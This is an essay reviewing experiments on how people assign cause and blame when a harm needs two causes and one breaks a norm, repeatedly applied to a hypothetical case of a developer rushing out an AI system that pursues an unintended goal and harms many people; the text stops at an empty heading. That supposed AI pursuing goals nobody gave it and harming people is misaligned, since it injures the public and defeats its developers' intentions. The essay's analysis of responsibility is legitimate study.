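# How people assign cause and blame when a harm needs two causes and someone broke a norm

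## What do people judge when they say who caused a disaster?

In psychology, a causal judgment is a person's rating of how much a particular event or agent caused a particular outcome. Nearly every harm has several causes, and people do not weigh them equally. When they explain a forest fire, they mention the match but not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Naming one contributing factor as "the" cause is called causal selection, and decades of experiments suggest that people tend to select whatever departed from a norm. This tendency also interests lawyers, because a finding about causes usually comes before a finding about blame.

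It would also matter after an accident with advanced AI. Suppose a developer fears that a rival is about to overtake it and releases an AI system before its staff have finished a safety test. The system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, and many people come to harm. The harm needed both the early release and the unintended goal. The test would have exposed the fault if the developer had waited, and the early release would have hurt no one if the system had kept to the goals its makers intended. The developer was racing, which means releasing or building AI faster than safety work allows because competitors might get there first. The system was misaligned, which means that it pursued goals, or used means, that its developers and users did not intend. Who or what caused the disaster?

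### Four questions in one

When people ask who caused a disaster, they are asking about one particular event. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, contrast questions of this kind ("Was Fred's smoking habit responsible for his lung cancer?") with general ones, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. Someone could be sure that racing makes accidents more likely and still be unsure what caused a particular accident. Even when people ask who caused a single event, they may want to know any of four things.

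People may want to know whether something was a cause at all. Courts commonly start from the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The early release and the system's behaviour both pass this test. The test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. Each of the three wounds would have killed him. He would have died even if any one of the marksmen had not fired, so under the but-for test none of the three shots caused his death. More recent accounts avoid this by considering whether the death would have depended on a given shot if the other marksmen had held their fire.

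On these formal accounts, a thing either is a cause or is not, but ordinary speakers are less strict. Livengood and Rose (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, report a pilot study in which 196 people read about a small election and said whether one man's vote was a cause of the winner's victory. When the winner beat the runner-up by 6 votes to 5, 68.9% said yes. When the result was 10 to 2, only 35.5% did, although the vote counts as a cause in both cases on the formal accounts. Some participants seem to have judged how much the vote mattered rather than whether it was a cause.

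Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch before any one of the other six could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive, so N is zero and the degree is 1. In the AI case, the early release and the system's behaviour each score 1 because the harm depended on each of them, so the measure does not distinguish between them. If people still judge the two differently, as they do in comparable cases when one cause broke a norm, something besides the pattern of dependence must be influencing their judgments.

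Blame is a moral judgment against an agent for an outcome, and it draws on intention, foresight and duty as well as on cause. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) write that "social perceivers blame people, not physics." On their account, an observer has to establish that an agent caused a death or a broken window before blaming anyone for it. Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor may have degree of responsibility 1 for the death but perhaps deserve no blame, if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what the agent knows. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody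 knows which one. Only that marksman causes the death, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

Under this definition, an AI developer that honestly put the chance of a dangerous fault at one in twenty has a degree of blame of 1/20, even though its estimate was low partly because it hadn't finished the test. Halpern notes that in legal argument, what the doctor should have known may matter more, which points to a remedy. By that standard, the developer's degree of blame is 1, because it would have known about the fault if it had finished the test.

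Ratings of cause and blame tend to rise and fall together. Mandel (2010), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, found that only people's ratings of causal impact predicted how much they blamed the actors, although theories of blame say that observers also consider control and foresight. There is some weak evidence that judgments of cause and blame can also differ. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, gave 99 people a case in which one man instructs another to attack a woman. In one version she dies of the attack; in the other she survives with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall because of it. Participants who read about the fall rated both men lower on causal responsibility and deserved punishment, but the drop in blame was not statistically significant. The evidence for a difference is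 weak because the p-values, .046 for causal responsibility and .076 for blame, are close together even though they fall on opposite sides of the usual .05 threshold.

Legal fault is the share of legal responsibility, often a percentage, that a jury assigns to a party. The inquest into the London siege ruled that the police had fired lawfully, so the marksmen caused the barrister's death but bore no legal responsibility for it. Unlike ratings, percentages have to add up to 100. In another of their studies, Cheung and colleagues let participants rate the two men freely, and the man who carried out the attack averaged 89.9 out of 100 for causal responsibility, against 75.0 for the man who ordered it. The researchers then converted these ratings into shares and averaged them with answers that participants had to make add up to 100. The result was 58.4 against 41.6. A reader who saw only these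 shares could easily conclude that people thought the man who ordered the attack was less than half responsible, when they had rated him 75 out of 100.

### Norms and causal structures

An event violates a norm when it departs from what usually happens (a statistical norm) or from what ought to happen (a prescriptive norm). Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, give the example of a sunny winter in Oregon, which violates a statistical norm because winters there are usually overcast. If the police ought to respect a defendant's rights, an officer who ignores them violates a prescriptive norm, even if most officers do the same. Livengood and Rose list norms of proper functioning separately, and give a bicycle with a stuck brake as an example of a violation. Zhang and colleagues count these norms as prescriptive, because a machine also ought to work in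 a certain way.

Whether behaviour is statistically normal depends on what it is compared with. In an example from Livengood and Rose, a two-year-old who smokes every day is behaving abnormally for a two-year-old but normally for himself. Similarly, a developer that cuts a test short to release early is doing something unusual if its rivals all finish their tests, but not if the whole industry is rushing to release. It may violate a prescriptive norm in either case. The system's behaviour also violates a norm, at least one of proper functioning. This makes the AI case messier than the typical experiment, in which one cause breaks a norm and the other is blameless.

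The experiments also distinguish cases by how the causes combine. In a conjunctive structure, the outcome occurs only if both causes occur, as when a motion detector goes off only if two people are in the room. In a disjunctive structure, either cause is enough, as when two people enter a room where one person would set off the detector. Halpern expresses the difference in equations for a forest fire (F), a lightning strike (L) and a dropped match (M), each equal to 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. If the wood is so wet that it takes both lightning and a match to light it, F = min(L, M). If either is enough, F = max(L, M). The AI case follows the first equation, because the harm requires both the early release and the system's misaligned goal.

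In a causal chain, an earlier cause brings about or enables a later one, which produces the outcome. For example, a guest leaves the gate open, the dog runs into the road and a cyclist swerves into a hedge. Cheung and colleagues use two diagrams to compare joint causes with a chain. In the first, two people attack the same victim and their attacks jointly lead to her death. In the second, one person instructs the other, and only the other attacks. Both people are still necessary for the death in the chain, but the second person's action now depends on the first's.

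The AI case fits either diagram, depending on how the teller describes the system's part in it. If the cause is that the system had the wrong goal, it had that goal before anyone released it. The goal and the release are then independent, and the harm has two joint causes. If the cause is what the system did to people, the case is a chain, because the system could do nothing to them until the developer released it and its conduct followed from the release.

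Whether the causes are described as joint or as a chain matters because different findings apply to each. Research on joint causes deals mainly with how ratings change when one cause breaks a norm. Research on chains has often found that people rate the later cause higher, as they did with the two men in the murder case. If the same were true of AI, the system would draw responsibility away from its developer, but results about a hired attacker may well not apply to software.

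The facts of a disaster don't force everyone to describe its cause the same way. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that the choice of which variables to include in a causal model is partly subjective, but that once the choice is made, how those variables depend on one another is a matter of fact. In their example of a serious traffic accident, an engineer might attribute the crash to bad road design, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to the pub near the highway, and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock find all these answers reasonable. They add that a lawyer who wants to blame faulty brakes must be able to justify the model behind the claim, and that the other side must know what would count as a legitimate attack on it. After an AI disaster, the developer's lawyers and the victims' lawyers could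 both give true accounts and still disagree about what to include.

### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which a researcher writes two versions of a short story that differ in one detail. Each participant reads one version and rates a statement of the form "X caused Y", often on a scale from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100. If the researcher assigns the versions at random, a reliable difference between the groups' average ratings must come from that detail.

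One much-used story is set in a philosophy department where a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, though people in both groups usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds none left. Icard and colleagues print the original beside a version that differs only in allowing professors to take pens too. Both groups still usually take pens, and the pens still run out only because both people took one, but participants who read this version are less inclined to call the professor the cause of the problem.

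Zhang and colleagues list several other things that affect causal judgments, including whether an agent intended the outcome, whether he acted or failed to act, and when in the sequence he did so. The strength of a vignette is that it can hold all of these constant and vary one. After a real catastrophe they would vary together, and an experiment on any one of them gives little idea of which would have the most influence if they favored different answers. Vignette studies are therefore better evidence that a tendency exists, and of its direction, than of how large it would be in public life.

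The stories are also short, and the harms in them are often minor. Those that Zhang and colleagues assembled, most of which a language model rewrote from the vignettes of earlier experiments, average about 163 words. The harm is often a missing pen or an alarm that goes off, and readers are not angry or bereaved when they judge it. Some researchers do use deaths, but Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that when the outcome is that severe, many ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to show. An AI disaster with many victims might produce the same clustering, with nearly everyone rating the developer close to the maximum.

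The participants are usually volunteers or paid respondents on the internet. The 90 people in the first murder study were British users of the recruitment site Prolific, who each received 70 pence. They did not have to defend their answers to eleven other people, as a juror might, and their answers had no legal consequences for anyone.

The hardest limit to get around is that whoever writes a vignette decides its facts. Participants learn that the alarm needed two people, and they have no reason to doubt it. The jury at the siege inquest had to settle such a question for itself. It criticised the police for, among other things, not considering whether to let the barrister's wife speak to him, and then had to decide whether a conversation with her would have saved him. The jurors concluded that it would have made no difference, but his family and friends argued that it would. In the AI case,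 the corresponding claim is that finishing the test would have exposed the fault, which is true only because it was written into the story. A real developer would have every reason to contest that claim, and two people who disagreed about it would be judging different causal structures.

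## When a harm needs two causes, why do people name the one that broke a norm?

### The match and the oxygen

People name the match, rather than the oxygen, as the cause of a forest fire. The usual explanation is that oxygen is always present, including on days when the forest does not burn, so mentioning it would not help explain why the forest burned on this one. Icard and colleagues imagine a place where people strike matches all the time but oxygen is hardly ever present, so fires break out only when it is. People there should be more willing to say that oxygen caused a fire, although the chemistry is the same.

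The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré built a theory on such observations in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that when people look for the cause of a harm, they usually stop at either an abnormal condition or a voluntary human act, meaning one that is free, deliberate and informed. Suppose one man drops a lighted cigarette into bracken. As the flames are about to go out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. On Hart and Honoré's account, the second man caused the fire, even though there would have been no flames to pour petrol on without the cigarette.

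Hart and Honoré also recognised that people often set the standard of what is normal themselves, through habit and convention. Their account can therefore cover conduct as well as physical conditions such as oxygen, but it leaves a difficulty, because people may habitually do something that is forbidden. Hart and Honoré worked from ordinary speech and court decisions, which rarely separate habit from rules, but an experiment can vary the two independently.

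### The pen experiment

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, wrote the story of the receptionist's pens, in which the professor and the assistant both take pens but only the professor breaks a rule by doing so. Asked about each person separately, participants agreed far more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

The story was a reply to the philosopher Julia Driver, who had suggested that wrongdoing might affect causal judgments only because it is unusual. If so, the professor would be no different in principle from the oxygen. But professors in this department routinely take pens, as the assistants do, so the rarity of the act cannot explain why people picked out the professor.

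One weakness of this comparison is that the professor and the assistant differ in rank as well as in what the rules allow them, and readers may expect more of a professor. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, avoided this problem by comparing ratings of the professor across two versions of the story. Each of 399 people recruited online read either the original or the version that allows professors to take pens too. In both, the receptionist has repeatedly emailed everyone reminders of the rule. Participants then rated the statement "Professor Smith caused the problem" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

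The average rating was 4.82 when the rule forbade the professor to take a pen and 2.39 when it allowed him to. The difference was 1.56 standard deviations (d = 1.56), and psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. The averages also fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. When the professor was allowed to take a pen, people tended to deny that he had caused the problem, even though the receptionist would still have had a pen if he hadn't taken one.

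This effect is called abnormal inflation. When an outcome needs two causes, people rate one of them higher if it violates a norm. The frequency of pen-taking, the professor's rank and the reminders can't explain the difference, since all three stay the same in the second version of the story. But that version doesn't separate the effect of the rule itself from the effect of anything readers might infer from it. A professor who takes a forbidden pen after several emails also seems inconsiderate, and that might affect the ratings too.

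The pattern also appears in a story from *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012), in which a company's mainframe crashes whenever two people log in at once. Until someone repairs it, the company permits logins only from the ground-floor terminal. Lauren logs in there at the same moment that Jane logs in from the second floor, and neither knows about the other. People are more likely to say that Jane caused the resulting crash than that Lauren did. Jane did not intend a crash, so the effect does not require an intent to harm.

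### Imagining that things had gone differently

Phillips and Knobe's group start from the idea that a causal claim depends on an imagined alternative. To say that the professor caused the problem is partly to say that it would not have arisen if he had left the pen alone. But people do not take every such alternative seriously. A disastrous presentation could not have happened without gravity, for example, but nobody would call gravity the cause. On this account, people find an alternative more relevant when it replaces something bad with something good. They therefore readily imagine the professor obeying a rule he has broken, but see little reason to imagine him acting differently when he has broken none.

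To test this, Phillips and colleagues showed participants a short conversation in which one person says the professor could have decided not to take a pen and another replies that this possibility isn't relevant. The researchers used participants' agreement with the reply to measure how relevant they found the possibility. Its relevance was rated 5.08 out of 7 when the professor broke the rule and 3.42 when he did not. The broken rule may make the alternative seem relevant, which then raises the causal rating, but the results also fit the opposite order, in which people first judge that the professor was the cause and therefore find the alternative relevant.

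The researchers therefore ran another experiment, with 234 people, in which the professor never broke a rule. Some participants summarised the story, and others wrote about what else the professor could have decided to do. Those who wrote about his other options rated him higher as a cause (3.04 against 2.34). This is better evidence that imagining alternatives affects causal judgment, because both groups read about a professor who broke no rule. Still, the difference of 0.70 is less than a third of the 2.43 points that the rule produced, and even the higher rating is on the "disagree" side of the scale. The researchers had expected a writing exercise to have a weaker effect than a moral violation. Asking people what else the professor could have done may also have hinted to some of them that he should have done it.

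Other psychologists think that people who say the professor "caused" the problem are mostly expressing blame. The pen experiment alone cannot show which explanation is right, since both predict a higher rating when the professor breaks the rule. Both also predict that after an AI accident, people would rate an early release as more of a cause if they thought the developer should have waited.

### Unusual acts and forbidden acts

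In the original pen story, the professor's act is forbidden but no more unusual than the assistant's. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009) tested a version in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors are not allowed to but always do. The assistant who takes a pen is therefore the one acting unusually. Icard and colleagues report that participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and that the assistant did not. When the two kinds of norm conflicted, the rule about who may take pens affected participants' judgments more than how often each group took them.

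The study gives much weaker support to the idea that frequency also matters. Roxborough and Cumby had predicted that the assistant would get a higher rating than in Knobe and Fraser's study because his act was now unusual, but he did not. They then compared ratings of the professor across the two studies and found a difference, which they took as evidence that statistical norms have some influence. Sytsma's group objected that nobody had planned this comparison in advance, that the participants were students in two different countries, and that one sample had only 18 people.

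Sytsma and colleagues reran the pen story in six studies, separating what is usual for a group from what is usual for the individual. The group's usual behavior did not significantly affect the ratings, whether the story mentioned a rule (151 people) or left it out (183 people). It had no significant effect in the largest study (760 people) either. They had predicted this because they think "everybody was doing it" may explain what someone did but does not excuse it.

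People rated a character higher as a cause if he regularly took pens than if he hardly ever did, which is the opposite of what abnormality would suggest. In one study with 216 participants, this effect reversed the original result. A professor who broke the rule but rarely took pens got a lower rating than an assistant who was allowed to take them and did so habitually. Abnormal inflation therefore does not always give the rule-breaker the higher causal rating. Some readers may have assumed that the habitual taker had removed several pens before the receptionist needed one, but habit still raised the ratings when the researchers rewrote the story to prevent this. Their explanation is that a person who often takes a risk makes eventual harm more likely, and they compare him to a habitual jaywalker.

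*Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2018) points the other way. The 453 participants saw a cartoon about a market place with two central parking spaces and a delivery truck that comes only on Fridays. Some participants saw a version in which the truck was kept out only if both spaces were full. Tom parked in one space every day. Ben parked in the other either every day or only on the Friday when the truck came and had to leave without delivering. When a sign had warned both men about the truck, participants gave Ben an average rating of 6.07 out of 10 if he had parked there only once, and gave Tom 4.86. Without the sign, the two ratings did not differ reliably.

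A habit makes someone more of a cause in the pen story and less of one in the car park, possibly because the habit does harm only in the pen story. Someone who keeps taking pens brings the shortage closer, while Tom's parking from Monday to Thursday doesn't affect whether the truck can park on Friday. If that is the reason, a developer that regularly cut its safety tests short would resemble the habitual pen-taker. Each release with shortened tests would have been another chance for something to go wrong, and a long record of them would probably count against the developer rather than make the latest one seem normal.

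Kirfel and Lagnado repeated their study with 735 people, this time making it impossible to know whether the truck would come on a given day. The difference between frequent and infrequent parking then disappeared. This could matter for AI accidents, because a developer that releases an untested system is also taking a chance on an uncertain outcome. However, the study varied how often people parked, not whether they were allowed to. In the pen and mainframe stories, the two acts are certain to produce the problem, so those stories don't show how much more people would see a forbidden act as a cause if it had only made a disaster more likely.

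### When people disagree about what is wrong

If people judge causes by what ought to happen, then people with different moral views should sometimes disagree about causes. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) tested this with controversial subjects, including abortion and euthanasia. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) report that the more wrong a participant in that study thought an abortion was, the more they regarded the doctor who performed it as the cause of what happened afterwards, even though everyone had read about the same act and consequences.

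Researchers cannot randomly assign people to oppose abortion, as they can assign them to read that the professor in the pen experiment broke a rule. Opponents and supporters may differ in other ways that affect how they read the story. But the study deals with convictions people already held, which are closer than a rule about pens to what divides the public after a real disaster.

So two groups who disagree about whether a company did wrong may also disagree about what caused the harm. In the AI case, some people will think the early release was reckless. Others may think the developer was right to hurry, perhaps because they trusted the rival even less. Both groups could accept an official finding that the full test would have exposed the fault. The first group would probably say the early release caused the disaster, while the second would be more inclined to name the fault in the system.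 An investigation could establish every fact about how the harm happened without ending their disagreement, because it would not settle whether the developer should have waited.

People also infer norms from causes. Gill and colleagues cite experiments by Lara Kirfel and others in which participants learned what had caused an outcome and inferred which norms applied. Someone who knows nothing about testing standards might read in a headline that a rushed release caused a disaster and conclude that the developer had broken a standard. Early news reports could therefore influence what people think the developer should have done, as well as what they think happened.

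### How large and reliable the effect is

The strongest evidence for abnormal inflation comes from two experiments by Gill and colleagues, who registered their methods and predictions before collecting data. In the first, 1,000 people in the United States each read one of five stories about two people, Sam and Brook. In one story, a library has two copies of a new book. Sam either borrows a copy normally or, because his unpaid fines bar him from borrowing, looks around and slips it into his bag. Brook takes the other copy in one of the same two ways. A third reader then finds no copies left, and participants rate how far they agree that Sam caused this.

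Breaking the norm raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points on the seven-point scale when Brook had behaved properly, and by 2.75 points when Brook had broken the norm too. The first figure is close to the 2.43 points that Phillips's group found for the professor. The experiment used five stories, so the effect does not depend on a peculiarity of the pen story. It also persists when both parties are in the wrong, as they would be if a developer released a system too early and the system then malfunctioned.

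The second experiment had 3,000 participants and used malfunctioning parts instead of people. In one story, a machine buzzes only if a red wire and a black wire both touch its battery. Participants read either that the red wire is supposed to touch the battery or that it belongs somewhere else in the machine. When the red wire was in the wrong place, participants rated it as more of a cause, by 0.98 points if the black wire was where it should be and by 1.55 points if both were out of place. A wire cannot be inconsiderate or deserve punishment, so this result is hard to explain as a moral reaction to the wire itself. It suggests that people would also see an AI system's misaligned behaviour as more of a cause because the system was not supposed to behave that way.

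These increases are roughly half the size of the ones for Sam, but they do not prove that people care less about malfunctions than about misconduct, because the questions differed as well as the stories. Participants in the first experiment rated whether Sam "caused" the outcome, while those who read about the machine rated whether the buzzing occurred "because" the red wire touched the battery.

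The effect can disappear when people are asked about a different verb. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers gave people a revised pen story that mentions only that the professor and the assistant each went to the receptionist's office to look for a pen. Participants again agreed more that the professor "caused the problem" when the department did not allow him to take pens (5.32) than when it did (3.70; d = 0.90). They agreed about equally in the two cases that he "took a pen" (5.82 and 5.97), although that also describes something he brought about. Schwenkler and Sievers acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because it took two people to cause the problem and only one to take the professor's pen. Even so, people polled on whether a developer "caused" a disaster might disagree more than people polled on whether it "released" the system that did the damage.

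All of these experiments lost many participants. Schwenkler and Sievers excluded 55 of their 126 for failing a comprehension check. Gill's group excluded 2,060 people from their second experiment, about two in five, because they failed a check question or shared an internet address with another participant. Excluding people who misread a story is reasonable, but the published figures therefore describe those who understood which person or part had broken the norm. After a real disaster, many people would not know what the developer's obligations were, or would have heard conflicting accounts. The effect could well be smaller among the public as a whole than among these participants.

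Gill and colleagues mention that other researchers have found the effect in children as young as five, using a simplified version of the pen story. This makes it unlikely that people need any knowledge of law or institutions to show the effect. Whether it is equally strong in countries with different attitudes to rules remains an open question.

### Failures to act

So far both causes have been things that someone or something did. A developer that skips a safety check has failed to do something, and failures are harder to pick out as causes because there are so many of them. A plant that dies of thirst while its owner is on holiday would have lived if the neighbour, the postman or the King had watered it. Its death depends on each of their failures in the same way. But if the neighbour had promised to look after the plant, people will say that the neighbour's failure killed it, and they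 won't mention the others.

Hart and Honoré addressed the problem with their idea of abnormality. A gardener who fails to water the flowers departs from what gardeners normally do, while it is normal for everyone else not to water them. In *Cause by Omission and Norm* (2017), Paul Henne, Ángel Pinillos and Felipe De Brigard use experiments to argue that norms explain which omissions people select as causes. Gill and colleagues cite Henne's work as evidence that norms affect how people judge omissions as well as actions.

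Whether people call a skipped safety check a cause should therefore depend a good deal on whether they think someone had a duty to do it. In the AI case, the developer did not finish its test, and no government inspector or customer who installed the system tested it. Any of them might have found the fault. If the law required the developer to test, or if the company had publicly promised to, people would have a clear reason to select its omission. If an inspector had the same duty, people would have two omissions to choose between. If nobody had a recognised duty to test, people might not think of the missing test as a cause at all, although the harm would have depended on it just as much.

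A person's motive can also affect whether people describe their conduct as doing harm or allowing it. In another experiment by Phillips and colleagues, a doctor disconnects an unconscious, homeless patient from a respirator. The patient could not have lived more than two weeks with it and dies quickly without it. In one version the doctor wants him to die with dignity, and in the other he thinks a "bum" is wasting his time. Participants rated the doctor's conduct on a scale from 1 ("allowed to end") to 7 ("ended"). The average was 3.01 for the compassionate doctor and 4.54 for the callous one, although both did the same thing to the patient.

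The experiment is only indirect evidence about skipped checks, because it varied the doctor's motive rather than his duty, and unplugging a machine is not a pure omission. But it does suggest that moral judgments affect which description people find natural. A developer could say that it merely failed to prevent what its system did, while its critics could describe the same decision as releasing a dangerous product. People who thought the developer had knowingly put its own interests ahead of everyone else's safety would probably find the critics' description more accurate.

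## When does one party's wrongdoing reduce the causal role given to another?

### A boy and two pounds of gunpowder

When someone breaks a norm, people see that person as more of a cause, and they may also see others as less of one. In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendants sold gunpowder to an eight-year-old boy. His parents, or his aunt when they were away, had custody of the powder for more than a week before he exploded it and injured himself. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the injury was not a "direct or proximate" consequence of the sale.

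Two years earlier, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had ruled on the boy's claim as his side first presented it, which left out the family's part. In that ruling, the court called the injury a proximate and natural consequence of selling two pounds of gunpowder to a child who did not understand it. The sellers' conduct was the same in both versions of the facts, but the court changed its view of the sale after learning what other people had done.

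*Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) recounts a case from Hart and Honoré in which a boy's mother and aunt hid gunpowder where they knew he could get at it, and their negligence relieved the sellers of responsibility. Kominsky and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge causes in the same way. The effect they describe, causal superseding, occurs when an outcome needs two causes and people rate one of them lower because the other violates a norm.

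But the court gave custody as its reason, and a careful family would also have had custody of the powder. So the case doesn't show whether the sale mattered less because the relatives were careless or because responsible adults had taken charge. An experiment can leave out the handover and vary only the wrongdoing.

### Four experiments

In the first experiment, 60 people read about a married couple, Bill and Sue. In one version, Bill buys the right-hand bookend of a pair from a friend. In the other, he steals it while the friend is in the bathroom. The next day, Sue buys the left-hand bookend from a shop. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Bill and Sue had each caused the couple to own the pair. The theft raised Bill's average rating from 4.80 to 5.97, as abnormal inflation predicts. It also lowered Sue's from 4.40 to 3.37, although she did the same thing in both versions.

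Kominsky and colleagues wanted the outcome to be neither good nor bad, so that nobody would have a reason to excuse Sue. But participants thought it was worse for the couple to own the pair when half of it was stolen.

The second experiment, with 120 people, therefore also varied the outcome. Billy and Suzy both log in to their company's central computer at nine in the morning, and nobody knows that two simultaneous logins will make it delete some emails. Billy is either allowed or forbidden to log in then, and the deleted emails contain either dangerous viruses or important customer information. When Billy broke the rule, Suzy's average rating fell from 4.12 to 2.13. Among people who read that the deleted emails contained viruses, it fell from 4.27 to 2.90.

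A wish to excuse the innocent cannot be the whole explanation, because people also gave Suzy less credit for getting rid of some viruses. A reader who wants to excuse her has a reason to deny that she caused the loss of customer information, but no reason to deny that she got rid of the viruses. If anything, one might expect people to give the credit to the employee who followed the rules.

That wish may still contribute when the outcome is bad. If the groups were of similar size, the published averages imply that Suzy's rating dropped by about 2.6 points when the emails held customer information, nearly twice the 1.37-point drop when they held viruses. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = .078), and a further analysis using participants' own ratings of the outcome did not detect one either. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment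 could easily have missed a real difference.

In the third experiment's story, Suzy's boss tells her to be at work at exactly nine. He tells Billy either to come at nine too or to stay away. Both arrive at nine and set off a motion detector. When the detector needed more than one person in the room, Billy's disobedience lowered the average rating of Suzy's causal role from 4.11 to 2.46. When one person was enough, his disobedience made no reliable difference (4.62 and 4.53). The researchers analysed answers from 234 people.

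The last experiment involved no wrongdoing. In it, 107 people read about a board game in which Alex rolls two dice and flips a coin at the same moment. He rolls a 12, the coin comes up heads, and he wins. In one version he needed both heads and a total above 2, a roll that was almost certain. In another he needed both heads and a total above 11, a roll that was very unlikely. People agreed much less that Alex "won because of the coin flip" when he had also needed the unlikely roll (2.88 against 5.19). If either heads or the right total was enough to win, the coin's rating hardly changed (4.46 against 4.27). An improbable event can therefore supersede another cause even when there is no wrongdoing and no second person.

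### Why the other act no longer seems enough

Kominsky and colleagues explain these results using two conditions that philosophers attach to causes. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if the outcome would happen given the cause. Sue's purchase is necessary for the pair whether Bill buys or steals his bookend, but the researchers think the theft affects how sufficient her purchase seems.

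Sufficiency always depends on the surrounding circumstances, but more in some cases than in others. If someone holds a lit match to gunpowder, it will explode under almost any circumstances that come to mind. If someone manufactures fireworks, a child may get hurt, but only if somebody sells them to the child and nobody supervises. The philosopher James Woodward calls the second kind of relationship "sensitive" and argues that people hesitate to call a factor a cause when its relationship to the effect is sensitive.

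This can't be the full account, because one can always think of some circumstance that would have made a difference. The match would have done nothing if the powder had been under water, but people ignore that possibility. The alternatives that matter are mostly those where something proper or expected replaces something wrong or unlikely, as in the explanation of abnormal inflation.

On this account, Bill's theft of the bookend leads people to imagine him leaving his friend's heirloom alone. Sue still buys her bookend in that case, but the couple end up with only one. Her purchase was enough to complete the pair only because Bill stole the other half, so people rate her causal role lower. When Bill buys his bookend honestly, people have little reason to imagine him not buying it, so in the possibilities they consider, Sue's purchase does complete the pair.

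In the board game, two dice total more than 2 in 35 of their 36 combinations, so in the easy version heads would have won the game for Alex almost every time. They total more than 11 in only one combination, so in the hard version heads would almost never have been enough. When heads wins on its own, the dice don't affect whether it is sufficient, and in that case the ratings did not change.

Kominsky and colleagues suggest that people do something similar with moral norms. On this account, people hold one act fixed, replay the rest of the story a few times, and tend to imagine the others behaving properly. To use invented numbers, if someone who has read about the theft imagines the bookend story ten times, and Bill behaves honestly in eight of them, Sue's purchase completes the pair only twice. The four experiments show that ratings change as this explanation requires, but they did not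 measure what participants imagined, so their support for it is indirect.

The explanation also doesn't account for why Bill's own rating goes up, as the researchers acknowledge, so people must be considering something besides sufficiency. Icard and colleagues later combined necessity and sufficiency in a single formula for causal strength.

According to Kominsky and colleagues, McGill and Tenbrunsel (2000) varied how easily people could imagine one of two causes having been different, and how likely that cause was to produce the effect. When the cause was likely to produce the effect, making it easier to imagine otherwise lowered the other cause's rating, as in superseding. When the cause was unlikely to produce the effect, making it easier to imagine otherwise raised the other cause's rating. A shortened safety test is easy to imagine otherwise but may seldom lead to a disaster, so it isn't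 clear that it would lower another cause's rating the way Bill's theft lowered Sue's.

### Is there only so much causation to go round?

A simpler explanation seems to be that people have a fixed amount of causation to assign, so giving more to the wrongdoer leaves less for everyone else. The averages from the first two experiments closely fit this pattern. Bill's average rating rose by 1.17 points when he stole the bookend, while Sue's fell by 1.03. Billy's rose by 2.01 points when he broke the rule, while Suzy's fell by 1.99.

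Kominsky and colleagues reject the idea, partly because people in other experiments don't treat causal responsibility as a fixed total. When an outcome needs the contribution of every member of a group, participants rate each member as fully responsible. In the murder case that Cheung and colleagues used, the average ratings of the attacker and the man who instructed him added up to almost 165 out of a possible 200, and neither man's rating limited the other's.

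Their other argument against the fixed-stock view is that Billy disobeys his boss in the same way whether the motion detector needs one person or two, but his disobedience lowers Suzy's rating only when the detector needs two. The gap in this argument is that the researchers did not ask anyone to rate Billy in that experiment. If his disobedience didn't raise his own rating when one person was enough, the fixed-stock view would also predict no change in Suzy's. Later studies help to close the gap, because they found that people tend to rate a norm violator lower when one person is enough. On the fixed-stock view, Suzy's rating should then have risen, but it did not.

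On the fixed-stock view, any new evidence of one party's wrongdoing in an AI disaster would make all the others seem less of a cause. If an inquiry found that a government inspector had taken a bribe, the developer would seem less of a cause even if the inspector's conduct had nothing to do with the developer's. On the sufficiency view, the bribe would have this effect only if an honest inspector would have stopped the release from doing harm.

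A second complication is that Sue, Suzy and the coin were all blameless, whereas a developer that cut short a safety test is not. The experiments by Gill's group give some idea of what happens when both parties are in the wrong. Any reduction Brook's misconduct made in Sam's rating was 0.45 points smaller if Sam had also broken the norm. The corresponding figure for the misplaced wires is 0.57. Someone else's wrongdoing therefore seems to reduce an offender's causal rating less than an innocent person's, although these differences do not show how much of the reduction remained.

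### When one act follows another

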